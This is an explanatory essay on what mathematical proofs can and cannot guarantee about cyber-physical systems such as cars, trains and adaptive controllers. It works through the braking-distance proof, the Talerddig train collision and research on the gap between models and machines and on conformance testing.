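# The limits of mathematical proof as assurance for cyber-physical systems

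## What does a proof about a physical machine establish?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses, decides about and acts on physical processes. Examples include cars with adaptive cruise control, aircraft, trains, warehouse robots and insulin pumps that adjust their own dose. Engineers call the physical part that the software controls the plant. In a car, the plant is the vehicle with its engine and brakes; for an insulin pump, it is the patient's body. The software continuously measures the plant through sensors and acts on it through motors, brakes or pumps, while the surroundings disturb both. This whole arrangement is called the closed loop. Safety is a property of the loop, so a car with flawless braking software can still be unsafe if its brakes are bad.

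Since the early 1990s, computer scientists and control engineers have looked for ways to prove mathematically that a control loop never reaches a dangerous state. A proof needs a mathematical object, so to prove something about a car, an engineer writes a model of the car and a precise statement of what the model must never do, then proves that the model never does it.

### Models and specifications

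A model of a machine controlled by software has to describe both the software's discrete steps and the continuous change of the physical world. A mathematical model that combines the two is called a hybrid system. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a house with a thermostat. The model has two modes, ON and OFF. Within each mode, differential equations (equations for rates of change) determine how the room warms or cools. The model switches to OFF when the room is 5 degrees above the set temperature and to ON when it is 5 degrees below. The outside temperature may vary in any way between −20 and 50 °C, as long as it changes by no more than 5 degrees an hour.

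The specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the house, it might be that the room, starting at 27 °C, never falls to 10 °C. Even a specification that seems obvious can be false as first written. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a bouncing ball released at height H and the claim that it always stays between the ground and H. The first version is false because it doesn't rule out throwing the ball upward at the start. The repaired version adds that the initial speed is zero, that gravity pulls downward and that the ball loses no speed in a bounce (a simplification, since weaker conditions would also work). With these additions, the claim can be proved. Each addition is an assumption, a condition that must be true of the real ball for the theorem to apply to it.

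### A car that must stop

The standard teaching example is a car on a straight road with an obstacle ahead. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) develops the example in stages, using a stop sign as the obstacle. The car travels at speed v, can accelerate at up to A and brakes at b. Its controller reads the sensors and sets the acceleration at least once every e seconds. Between readings, the car keeps the acceleration last set. The model needs the bound e because otherwise the next reading might never come.

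When may the controller allow the car to speed up? Only when the car could still stop after the worst that can happen before the next reading, which is e seconds of full acceleration. In that time the car covers v·e + A·e²/2 and reaches the speed v + A·e. Braking from a speed u takes u/b seconds at an average speed of u/2, and so uses up u²/2b. Putting v + A·e in place of u and adding the two distances gives

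d = v·e + A·e²/2 + (v + A·e)²/2b,

and over a common denominator this becomes

d = [v² + (A + b)(A·e² + 2·e·v)] / 2b.

With v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), A = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and e = 0.5 s, the car covers 10.25 m before the controller can react. It is then moving at 21 m/s and needs another 36.75 m to stop, so the safe distance is 47 m. Adding a fixed margin to the ordinary stopping distance could not replace this calculation, because the extra distance needed grows with speed.

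In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues arrive at the same expression for robots that steer around stationary obstacles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) applies the same worst-case reasoning to one car following another. It assumes that the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes gently, while the front car brakes as hard as it can. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) turns those following distances into formal theorems, including one for two cars that approach each other head-on in the same lane.

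The derivation so far covers a single decision, but a drive contains thousands. To cover them all, the proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. Here, the invariant is that the gap to the obstacle is at least v²/2b, the distance the car needs to stop from its current speed. If the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the condition still holds. If it accelerates, the test against d ensures that enough room to stop will remain e seconds later. By induction, the condition holds for any number of passes, so on a drive of any length the car can always stop within the remaining gap and never passes the obstacle.

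A car that never moves also satisfies this specification. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved liveness properties, which show that their robot can reach its waypoints and get through intersections while obeying the safety rule.

### Ways of getting a proof

Theorem proving is the verification method closest to ordinary mathematics. A person and a program together build a chain of logical steps, and a computer checks each one. A leading logic for hybrid systems is differential dynamic logic, or dL. Its typical formula, P → [α]Q, means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of α, a hybrid program whose statements may include differential equations. For the car, the formula has the shape init → [(ctrl; plant)∗](p ≤ S), where p is the car's position, S is the obstacle's, and the star stands for any number of repetitions of one control decision followed by some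 driving. Proof rules break such a formula into simpler ones. For example, a program that may do either of two things is safe exactly when both are safe. A proof about a loop needs an invariant. The remaining formulas are statements of real arithmetic, which a decision procedure can settle, though sometimes slowly. The tool KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X implement the method. Failed proof attempts can also be informative. When Quesel and colleagues removed the distance test, KeYmaera produced a counterexample with the car 23 m before the sign at 986 m/s, an unrealistic speed that the formula did not exclude. The incomplete proof still yielded almost exactly the missing braking condition. According to Platzer, KeYmaera X helped verify ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification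 and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies dL in the same loop form to a component of the driving software Autoware.

Model checking replaces the human prover with an automatic, exhaustive search of the model's states. The search ends by either confirming that no bad state is reachable or finding a run that leads to one. Positions and speeds take infinitely many values, so the tools handle whole sets of states at once, and they restrict the models they accept so that the search can be automated. Uppaal, one of the best known, takes models whose only continuous quantities are clocks. For these models, an algorithm can always determine whether a bad state is reachable. If even one clock can pause and resume, no algorithm can do so for every model, a result that Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan credit to Henzinger and co-workers. SpaceEx accepts physical motion if the equations and conditions are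 linear, but the car's distance test is nonlinear because it contains v². SpaceEx's search may also never finish, and a person has to inspect its counterexamples because some come from the tool's approximations and correspond to no run of the model.

Reachability analysis computes the reachable set, meaning all the states that a system can get into from given starting states and inputs. Computing this set exactly is usually infeasible, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set with a convenient shape (such as a box, an ellipsoid or a symmetric polytope known as a zonotope) that contains every reachable state. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the model is safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the model may never enter them. The method is largely automatic, but it normally covers only a finite stretch of time. *From Zonotopes to Proof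 Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to unlimited time by induction. If every state in some set leads back into the set after one control period, and stays safe in between, the system is safe forever. The paper also points out that the tools run on rounded arithmetic and on fast numerical code that nobody has proved correct. The tools are therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to count but is not itself proved. Hellwig and colleagues shrink the trusted base by using the fast tool to find a candidate set and KeYmaera X to check it.

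A barrier certificate proves safety without computing reachable sets. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the method in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. It requires a function B of the state that is zero or negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. B therefore can't become positive, so the system can't reach an unsafe state. *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) sets out a variant in which B must never increase along any trajectory. For a car at position p and speed v, already braking at rate b, B = p + v²/2b − S meets this condition. Its rate of change is v − v = 0, so a car that starts with B at or below zero keeps it there and never passes S. Checking a certificate can be this short, but finding one is harder,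 and Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe the search for barrier certificates of general nonlinear systems as an open problem.

### What the proof covers and tests cannot

All these methods can cover infinitely many runs, which no amount of testing can do. A test drive is one run, at one speed, with the controller acting at particular moments. The braking theorem covers every speed, every value of A, b and e, and every pattern of controller timing within the limit. Speeds and times are real numbers, so the theorem covers uncountably many runs, but its proof is finite because each step uses a formula that represents them all. A proof can also cover many controllers. In a later stage of their example, Quesel and colleagues let the controller choose any acceleration from −b to A whenever the distance test permits, so the same proof applies to both cautious and aggressive cruise controls.

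Mitsch and colleagues write that testing and simulation can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. A systematic search that finds no failures also leaves open whether any exist. For statistical reasons, an affordable amount of test driving cannot establish a very low accident rate. But a field test has one advantage over any proof because it uses the real car, with its own tyres, on a real road. Simulation and proof both start from a model, and a proof about the model does not establish that the model is realistic.

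### The same theorem on a wet road

Suppose the engineers gave the controller the value b = 6 m/s², but rain has made the road slippery and it now allows only 3 m/s². The car is 47 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. The distance test passes, so the controller may let the car accelerate for half a second. Braking then begins at 21 m/s with 36.75 m to go. At 3 m/s² the car needs 73.5 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(21² − 2·3·36.75) ≈ 14.8 m/s, about 53 km/h.

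The proof contains no errors, and the theorem still holds for every car that brakes at b. But this car no longer brakes at b because of the weather. A more careful check of the proof would not have revealed this.

One remedy is to choose a more pessimistic value for b. Mitsch and colleagues note that b may stand for the minimum specification of the brakes or for whatever braking the current terrain allows, and Quesel and colleagues include versions of the model with a range of braking strengths and with a factor for road conditions. With b = 3, a car travelling at 20 m/s would not accelerate unless it had 83.75 m of clear road, which would prevent the wet-road crash but make the controller more restrictive than necessary on dry roads. The proof would still depend on an assumption about braking. On a patch of ice that gave 1 m/s², the same car would need 230.75 m.

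Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey that collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers, turn this situation into a general rule. They call a property proved of the model an abstract guarantee. The matching property of the real machine in its real surroundings is an operational guarantee. Assumptions connect the two:

(the model has the abstract guarantee) and (the assumptions are true) ⇒ (the machine has the operational guarantee).

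A proof establishes only the abstract guarantee. For the car, that is the theorem about p and S, while the operational guarantee is that this vehicle, on the roads where people drive it, does not hit stationary obstacles in front of it. The second follows from the first only under a list of assumptions that is long for so small a model. The brakes must deliver at least b immediately, the engine must never exceed A, and the controller must never run late. The sensors must report position and speed exactly and detect every obstacle, and the obstacle must not move towards the car. Rain made one of these assumptions false, so the operational guarantee no longer held.

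Li and colleagues require an assumption to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be untrue. For example, "The brakes give at least 6 m/s² on every road this car uses" is falsifiable because a measurement of weaker braking on a wet road would refute it. They left unfalsifiable statements like "The environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey.

A machine can still be safe when one of the proof's assumptions fails. For example, a car that starts braking 150 m away will stop in time on the wet road. But the proof no longer gives a reason to be confident that the machine is safe. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, the abstract of a talk about the tool, says that "all bets are off" when a system does not fit its model.

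## How do models of physical systems differ from the systems themselves?

In the wet-road crash, one number in the model was wrong. Engineers can at least see such a number and argue about it. But many other differences between models and machines come from things nobody put in the model, such as a vibration, a computer delay, a broken relay or a driver's expectations.

### Wrong parameters

A parameter is a fixed number in a model, such as a vehicle's mass or its braking rate. Engineers measure it on some machines in some conditions, or copy it from a standard. A proof then relies on that number being correct for every machine in all conditions.

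On the evening of 21 October 2024, two passenger trains collided head-on near Talerddig in Wales, on the mostly single-track Cambrian lines. One passenger died. The westbound train should have waited in a passing loop for the other train, but it slid about 1,080 m past its stopping point and was moving at 39 km/h when they collided. *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), the final report of the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, makes it possible to separate the role of the signalling from that of the rails.

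The Cambrian lines have no conventional lineside signals. Instead, the European Train Control System (ETCS) gives each train permission by radio to travel up to a certain point. A computer on the train continuously compares the train's speed with the speed from which it could still brake in time, and applies the brakes if the driver is going too fast. In this case, ETCS applied the full service brake when the train was travelling at about 91 km/h and was 640 m from its stopping point. About six seconds later it applied the emergency brake, which on this type of train is no stronger.

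On rails with good grip, full braking slows such a train at about 0.88 m/s², so from 91 km/h on level track it stops in about 360 m, well before its stopping point. This train slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance to between 820 and 1,100 m. It passed its stopping point at 54 km/h and left the loop onto a downhill stretch where the grip was so poor that the brakes, still fully applied, only cancelled the pull of gravity.

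So the signalling required braking early enough for a train that brakes as expected, but it could not ensure that the rails had enough grip. Network Rail, which owns the track, had taken the braking figures from an industry standard for "normal" grip, which the standards did not define. According to a 2010 Network Rail document, the engineers did not assume worse grip because allowing for every level would have made the system too conservative in ordinary running, and drivers were expected to adapt when grip was very low. The designer of the car's controller faces the same choice when picking a value for b.

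However, RAIB estimated that the peak coefficient of friction on the approach was 0.06, within the range that an industry manual describes as typical of autumn mornings. In that range, these trains need to drop sand on the rails to brake reliably, as the standard expects. RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies involved had recognised how much more the new signalling depended on the sand.

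Confidence in the braking figures also weakened other protection. Conventional signalling normally keeps 180 m of track clear beyond a stop signal in case a driver misjudges the braking. At Talerddig the distance was 81 m, because ETCS was expected to prevent longer overruns. The risk assessment quoted a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for a train exceeding its permitted speed or distance, but this was a required maximum, not an observed frequency. Nobody assessed this loop in detail, with a single line and a steep descent just beyond it. RAIB calls the mismatch between the safety models for the signalling and the trains a "possible" underlying factor, and treats the poor grip, the absence of sand and the approach speed as more direct causes. A machine-checked proof of the signalling software would not have changed the stopping distances, because it would have had to assume a braking rate.

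The train at Talerddig had less than half its expected braking, but far smaller errors can make some controllers fail. A control loop's gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the control action can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable, meaning that errors grow instead of dying away. By the 1970s, theorists had proved that a design called the linear-quadratic regulator always tolerates an error of at least a factor of two if the controller knows the plant's complete state. Most controllers have to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements. Adding an optimal estimator gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, which minimises a weighted average of error and control effort for its model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this design has no guaranteed margins.

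Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. Two numbers in it, d and f, depend on how heavily the designer penalises errors and how strong the designer expects disturbances to be. Both are always greater than 4. If the real control action is m times as strong as in the model, the loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, that is, m < 1 + 1/(d·f).

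With d = f = 10, the loop becomes unstable once the control action is 1% stronger than the model predicts. Larger values of d and f make this margin arbitrarily small, and it stays below 6.25% for every choice of weights in this example. A proof of stability for m = 1, where the control action matches the model exactly, would be correct but almost useless to someone building the device. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for LQG controllers, although it doesn't show that all of them are fragile. Doyle therefore concluded that engineers must test the margins of each design.

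### Omitted dynamics

Every model leaves out some motion, such as the flexing of a robot's arm or the lag of a valve. Engineers usually leave out the fastest parts because they expect these to die away before they matter. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that this can go badly wrong with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while running, because the designer knows the system only roughly.

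In the late 1970s, theorists proved several adaptive control algorithms stable. All the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between the control input and the measured output. For a cart pushed by a motor it is two, because force changes speed and speed changes position. Any lag in the motor or the sensor raises the number. Since real plants always have some extra lag at high frequencies, the assumption was never quite true.

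Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant (the system being controlled) that responds over about a second, then added a well-damped part that reacts about fifteen times faster and doesn't affect the steady output. The control loop was stable with this addition when the controller's two settings were frozen at their starting values. When the controller was allowed to adapt those settings, a command signal oscillating at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second) made the loop unstable within 20 seconds of simulated time. At that frequency, the extra lag puts the plant's response exactly half a cycle behind the command, so the controller's corrections reinforce the error. The loop stayed stable when the command oscillated at 8 radians per second instead.

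Avoiding one bad frequency is not enough, because a small disturbance in the measured output can do the damage at any frequency. The controller changes each setting at a rate proportional to the output error multiplied by another measured signal. A disturbance sin ωt gets into both, so their product contains

sin² ωt = ½ − ½ cos 2ωt.

The controller keeps adding up the ½, which does not average out over time as the cosine does. In one run with a constant command, the output seemed to settle into a small steady wobble while one setting drifted for hundreds of seconds, until the loop failed. An engineer who stopped that test early would have thought the controller worked. Weaker disturbances only delay the failure, which takes about four times as long when the disturbance is halved.

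The argument was over what to do about the assumption; nobody had found an error in the stability proofs. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström proposed another explanation, that a constant command carries too little information to determine two settings, so the controller drifts among many pairs that fit the data equally well. On this view, designers could add a sufficiently strong, slow oscillation to the command, or switch adaptation off when the data are poor. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that richer inputs help, but warned that the controller might still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

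Later work proved some of the robustness that earlier theorems lacked. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that an adaptive controller can withstand unmodelled dynamics if it keeps its settings within a boundary. Their result also has conditions: the plant must be linear, its properties must not change with time, and the controller must be able to measure the plant's state.

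### Idealised time, arithmetic and events

Equations of motion use exact real numbers and continuous time, but a digital controller works with rounded numbers and takes readings at intervals. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) points out that a computer cannot store π exactly, so a simulation of an equation is a different model from the equation. Sampling can also hide motion completely. If a sensor is read ten times a second, a vibration of ten cycles per second looks the same as no vibration, because every reading falls at the same point in the cycle.

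Timing is a bigger problem than rounding in many designs. A program in an ordinary language such as C defines which results follow from which inputs, but not how long the computation takes. Even if the program has only one possible result and the equations of motion have only one solution, the combined system can behave in several ways, depending on when the result reaches the motor.

Lee (2016), in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, a set of lecture slides, describes a remedy called Ptides, which gives every event a time stamp. Suppose that a reading on one computer must trigger an action on another after a fixed delay D. The action happens on time if

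D ≥ C₁ + C₂ + L + E,

where C₁ and C₂ are the longest computing times at the two ends, L is the longest network delay and E is the largest disagreement between the clocks. If these are 2, 3, 5 and 1 milliseconds, a delay of 11 milliseconds is enough. The designer no longer has to pretend that computing takes no time, but has to rely on four limits instead. Engineers can measure these, and if one of them fails, the software can often notice because events arrive out of order.

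Models also represent some physical events as instantaneous. Real objects bend, heat up and vibrate when they collide, but a simple model only changes their speeds at a single moment. Lee uses such collisions to argue that deterministic models, which allow exactly one behaviour for each starting state and set of inputs, have a limit that better measurements cannot remove.

In one example, three balls are on a line, with the middle one at rest and the outer two approaching it at 1 m/s. The left and middle balls have mass 1, the right ball has mass 2, and collisions lose no energy. If the left ball hits first, the middle ball ends up at rest. If the right ball hits first, the middle ball ends up moving left at 7/9 m/s. These outcomes stay the same however short the interval between the impacts, but when the impacts coincide exactly, Newton's laws allow both. Lee calls this the incompleteness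 of determinism, because a sequence of models that each have one outcome can approach a model that has more than one. He credits the formal result to his paper *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling* (2016). Replacing the rigid balls with springs restores a single outcome but makes the model chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

Lee lists three limits besides incompleteness. Some systems are too complex for a deterministic model, people cannot write one for things they do not know, and even a correct one gives poor forecasts of a chaotic system.

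These limits are serious for anyone who needs to predict exactly what a machine will do, but a safety proof usually doesn't need such exact predictions. The braking proof, for example, let the controller's timing vary and still covered every case. Similarly, a model of the three balls can allow both outcomes, and a proof can show that both are safe. Lee recommends such nondeterministic models where deterministic ones fail, and model checkers handle them well. Chaos can still make a proof harder, since the set of possible states may spread until it includes unsafe ones.

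No instrument could confirm that two events were exactly simultaneous, but events close enough together to make their order uncertain are common. When a walking robot puts down two feet almost together, its designer may not know which will touch first, and a simulation that tries only one order could miss a fall. The designer can include both orders once someone has thought of them. Lee's four limits don't prevent this, but they also don't help anyone identify cases missing from the model.

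### Surroundings, sensors, parts and people

Nobody designs a machine's surroundings, and they can change faster than a model's assumptions. At Talerddig, a treatment train had cleaned the rails with water jets the evening before the accident, and contractors had recently removed almost all the vegetation from the cuttings beyond the loop. Even so, RAIB estimated that the peak friction there dropped from 0.06 to 0.035 within about 300 m of the stopping point.

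Other vehicles are also part of the surroundings, and they act on their own information. The eastbound train kept coming because it still had permission to proceed. On this line, ETCS had no function to stop it automatically before the runaway came into direct conflict with its route. Network Rail could have requested such a function but had not. According to RAIB, stopping the eastbound train would have made the collision less violent but would not have prevented it.

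A controller acts on estimates of the world, so a model that gives it exact values leaves out a source of error. If the speedometer in the braking example read 19 m/s when the true speed was 20 m/s, the controller would compute a safe distance of about 43 m instead of 47 m. ETCS calculates how far a train has travelled since the last beacon on the track. The uncertainty in this estimate grows with distance, so ETCS treats the train as longer than it is. The 81 m beyond the stopping point at Talerddig allowed for this uncertainty, not for a train that could not brake. Designers can also state limits on missing data. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that permits at most k lost measurements in any m consecutive ones. Comparable limits are much harder to justify for learned perception.

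Parts also fail, sometimes in ways that routine checks cannot detect. Staff tested the automatic sander on the Talerddig train the day before the accident by pressing a button and watching sand come out. But the test button drew power from a different circuit and bypassed a relay that the sander needed in service. The sander probably failed because of electrical faults in the part of the circuit that the button bypassed. A fuller depot test nine days before the accident had also recorded no fault, perhaps because one of the faults was intermittent. Signalling equipment can fail too. RAIB has opened a preliminary examination of a "wrong side" failure of ETCS (one that leaves the railway less safe) near Welshpool on 15 September 2026.

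People are harder to model than relays because they respond to the machine and to their own experience of it. The driver said that using the separate emergency sander had not come to mind. The driver expected the grip to come back, as it always had in earlier slides. This expectation had some basis, since the train was slowing as it went through the loop and at that rate would have stopped soon after leaving it. The driver then concentrated on calling the signaller, who got the impression from the driver's calm voice that the train would stop.

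The cab display may also have played a part. In RAIB's test runs, warnings about one speed limit could hide the early warnings about the next. RAIB also cites research suggesting that signalling inside the cab can lead drivers to react to alarms instead of planning ahead. The 2010 document had relied on drivers adapting to very low grip. The new safety system could therefore have made a driver model based on behaviour under the old signals less accurate.

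Unlike these sources of error, attackers can search for whatever the model omits. A drone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, is typically a chip containing a tiny vibrating mass. When the drone turns, the mass moves sideways, and the chip converts this movement into a rate of turn. Sound close to the mass's natural frequency can shake it in much the same way, so the chip registers a rotation that is not happening. The flight controller then compensates for this false rotation and tips a level drone.

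Bug-free code and encryption offer no protection here, because the false signal enters as physical motion before any software processes it. A proof may well have assumed that the gyroscope's error stays within some bound, and ordinary flights may have supported that assumption, but an attack can push the error past the bound and keep it there. The adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues studied are vulnerable in the same way. A disturbance at 16.1 radians per second might be unlikely by chance, but someone who knew the plant could produce it on purpose. Designers can shield the sensor or compare its readings with those of a sensor that works on a different physical principle, but they then have to consider what might disturb both.

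### Making the machine fit the model

Lee defends deterministic models on the grounds that engineers can change either the model or the machine when the two disagree. He argues that scientists value a model for how well it matches a physical system, while engineers value a physical system for how well it matches a model. An astronomer whose planet strays from its predicted path has to correct the prediction, but a manufacturer can throw away a chip that gives a wrong answer. For Lee, the question is therefore whether engineers can build machines that follow a deterministic model with high probability.

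His best evidence is digital electronics. Transistors are noisy and vary from one to the next, yet chips carry out the same logical operations billions of times a second for years. Processor flaws do occur, but no other kind of machine follows its model so closely. A precise model also makes clear what counts as a fault.

Railways use the same strategy when they use sand, water jets and friction gel to make the track fit the braking figures. In RAIB's simulations, a train with working sanders would have avoided the accident. But this adds equipment that can break, and both the sander and a gel applicator further down the hill had failed. RAIB therefore recommended improving the sanders and their tests, and also recommended that Network Rail review the assumptions behind its simple assessments of overrun risk.

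Lee's argument is most convincing for parts that a factory can inspect and reject. It is less convincing for weather, drivers and other traffic, which a manufacturer cannot reject. In those cases, engineers have to widen the model, restrict where the machine operates, or accept that the proof will not always apply.

### Which assumptions do researchers state?

Engineers can check written assumptions more easily. Li and colleagues surveyed the assumptions that researchers tend to write down, using papers published between 2014 and 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking and protecting a system while it operates. They looked for every condition attached to a guarantee, including those introduced by phrases such as "provided that". They developed 14 tags from the passages rather than a fixed list, and had a sample of 10–20% coded twice to check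 consistency. Because an assumption could have several tags, they applied the 14 tags 637 times to 423 assumptions, and grouped them into four categories.

| Category | Share of tags | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | the form of the model, its fit to the plant, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | surroundings, other agents, people, faults and tampering, outside tools such as simulators |
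| Physical | 18.7% | physical behaviour, limits of motors and brakes, starting states, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | measurement errors and delays, recognition of objects |

Most tags in the modelling category concern the form of the mathematics, for example that a function is smooth enough for a theorem to apply, rather than whether a model matches a machine. Claims that the model fits the plant over a stated range account for 14.3% of all tags.

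The 8.5% for sensing and perception looks low for machines that depend on sensors. Li and colleagues think that many papers assume accurate sensing without saying so. This is plausible, since papers rarely stated such assumptions even where a guarantee depended directly on measurement quality. The count alone cannot confirm it, because some authors include perception in a larger abstract model, as the team acknowledges, and others may have studied problems in which sensing matters little.

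The percentages also don't show which assumptions fail most often in operation or do the most harm when they fail. One unstated condition about grip could matter more than a dozen about smooth functions. Because the team left out research on security, human interaction and real-time scheduling, the survey cannot show how well those fields document their assumptions about attackers, operators and late computations.

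## Can tests show that a model fits the machine?

The claim that a model fits its machine is an assumption that measurements can refute. But engineers first have to decide what "fits" means, because a model that predicts a car's position to within a metre may be good enough for planning a route but useless for parking. The survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses the term conformance relation for a formal definition of how a model's behaviour relates to that of a more detailed model or the real system. Researchers have proposed many such relations, which differ in what properties proved for the model carry over to the machine.

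### What "fits" can mean

Suppose an engineer puts a machine in a known starting state, applies a known sequence of inputs and records the outputs at every time step. The starting state and the inputs make up a test case, and the recorded outputs are a trace. Repeating the test case can give a different trace, because disturbances vary. A model that allows for varying disturbances has a set of possible traces for each test case.

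Trace conformance requires the model to be able to reproduce every trace the machine can produce. Any statement about the order and timing of outputs that is true of all the model's traces is then also true of the machine. For example, if the car in the model always slows down within half a second of a rise in brake pressure, the real car does too.

Reachset conformance is a weaker requirement. At every time step of every test case, the set of outputs the model can reach must contain the set the machine can reach. If the model can't be past the obstacle at any step, the car can't be either. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes this relation as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties of this kind from the model to the machine.

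A reachset-conformant model can still be wrong about how one step follows from another. The following example is adapted from *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026). In a model of a pendulum, a random push moves the pendulum to the left or the right, and it is still on that side one step later. The real pendulum has swung to the opposite side by then. The model is reachset-conformant because, at each step, the modelled and real pendulums can each be on either side. But "the pendulum stays on one side" is true of the model and false of the machine. A stricter relation, simulation conformance, also requires the model to reproduce internal states, such as the pendulum's speed when the only output is its angle. Properties of those states then carry over from the model to the machine, but engineers have to be able to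 measure the states.

Industrial design tools rarely support models with many possible traces, so engineers mostly use deterministic models, which give one trace per test case. No real machine will match that trace exactly. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) therefore defines conformance as closeness in both time and value. Two traces are (τ, ε)-close if every sample in either trace has a counterpart in the other that is less than τ earlier or later and differs in value by less than ε. Without the tolerance in time, a gearbox that shifts 10 milliseconds late would differ greatly from even a good model for those 10 milliseconds.

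When a model and a machine behave similarly, a property proved for the model holds for the machine only in a weaker form. If the model car never comes within 2 m of an obstacle and ε is 0.5 m, the real car never comes within 1.5 m, at least at the sampled moments. An engineer who needs 1.5 m of clearance must therefore prove 2 m for the model. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) proves a similar general result for another measure of distance, showing that traces that are close together satisfy similar formulas in a logic of timed events.

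### Searching for a mismatch

Abbas and colleagues test conformance by running the model and the implementation with the same starting conditions and inputs. An optimisation program then searches for inputs that make the two outputs diverge. They prefer this to checking the implementation against its specification alone, because much of what a complex machine does is not in any specification.

In one experiment, researchers altered a benchmark system with 16 operating modes in 15 different ways. An altered version conformed if, whenever its mode differed from the original's, the two were back in the same mode within half a second. The team ran 20 searches of up to 500 tests on each version and found violations in 12 of the 15. One of these 12 was much harder to catch than most of the others. Only 13 of its 20 searches found a violation, and the other seven each ran 500 tests and missed the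 fault. The experiment used computer models, which are far cheaper to test than cars.

Tests of a model's fit therefore have the same limit as tests of a machine's safety. A single trace outside the model's predictions refutes conformance if the sensors were working. But no finite number of traces inside the predictions can prove conformance in general, as Lützow and Althoff note for reachset conformance.

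### Building a model around the measurements

Engineers can construct a model that fits all their data from the start, instead of testing a finished one. Ordinary model fitting minimises the average error, but a safety proof depends on the largest error. Reachset-conformant identification therefore adds disturbances to a simple model and makes them just large enough for the model to cover every measurement.

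Suppose a car should brake at 6 m/s². The engineer adds a disturbance of at most α to the model, so it allows any braking rate from 6 − α to 6 + α. In three tests, the car brakes for one second from 20 m/s. Without the disturbance, the model predicts a final speed of 14 m/s, but the measured speeds are 13.8, 14.1 and 14.6 m/s, which correspond to braking at 6.2, 5.9 and 5.4 m/s². The smallest α that covers all three is 0.6. If the engineer may also move the central value to 5.8, α = 0.4 is enough.

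With several disturbances, the choice is less obvious. A speedometer error of up to 0.6 m/s would explain the same three readings without any variation in the brakes. But after three seconds of braking, the uncertain brakes would make the speed uncertain by 1.8 m/s, while the speedometer error would still be 0.6 m/s, so longer tests can help tell these explanations apart. Lützow and Althoff choose a size for each disturbance, all at the same time. They make the model's reachable sets as small as possible while requiring every measurement to lie in the reachable set for its time step. If the disturbance sets are zonotopes (symmetric shapes common in reachability analysis) and straight-line approximations replace the curved parts of the equations, this becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

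Knowing the physics makes the reachable sets much smaller. Lützow and Althoff simulated four systems, including a walking pedestrian and a chaotic system of equations, and fitted models to 100 data sets from each. When the program was given the equations and the places where disturbances entered, the sets were on average as small as those from the true disturbances. When it could only add an error to the outputs, the sets were 1.88 times as large by the paper's measure. For the two nonlinear systems, they also had a program find the equations from data, and the sets were about 6.5 times as large.

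### Experiments on a car and a brake

Lützow and Althoff also applied the method to EDGAR, a real automated research vehicle. They fitted the disturbances to 84 short test cases of six time steps each and checked the result on 304 other cases of ten steps each. When they supplied the vehicle's dimensions and steering ratio, the model's reachable sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements, compared with 93.6% when the program also had to estimate these parameters.

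These percentages are shares of individual measurements, so the share of test cases with a violation could be much higher. If the 304 test cases contain 3,040 measurements, 1.1% of them is about 33, and if each came from a different test case, more than a tenth of the test cases would include a violation. Tripling the disturbances made both models cover every measurement. But the team found that factor by looking at the validation data, so those data are no longer an independent check on the enlarged models. The paper attributes the need for such a large factor to outliers and suggests that removing them would also help. Removing an outlier is reasonable if a sensor glitched, but if it came from a real event, such as driving over a patch of ice, it might be the measurement that matters most for a safety proof.

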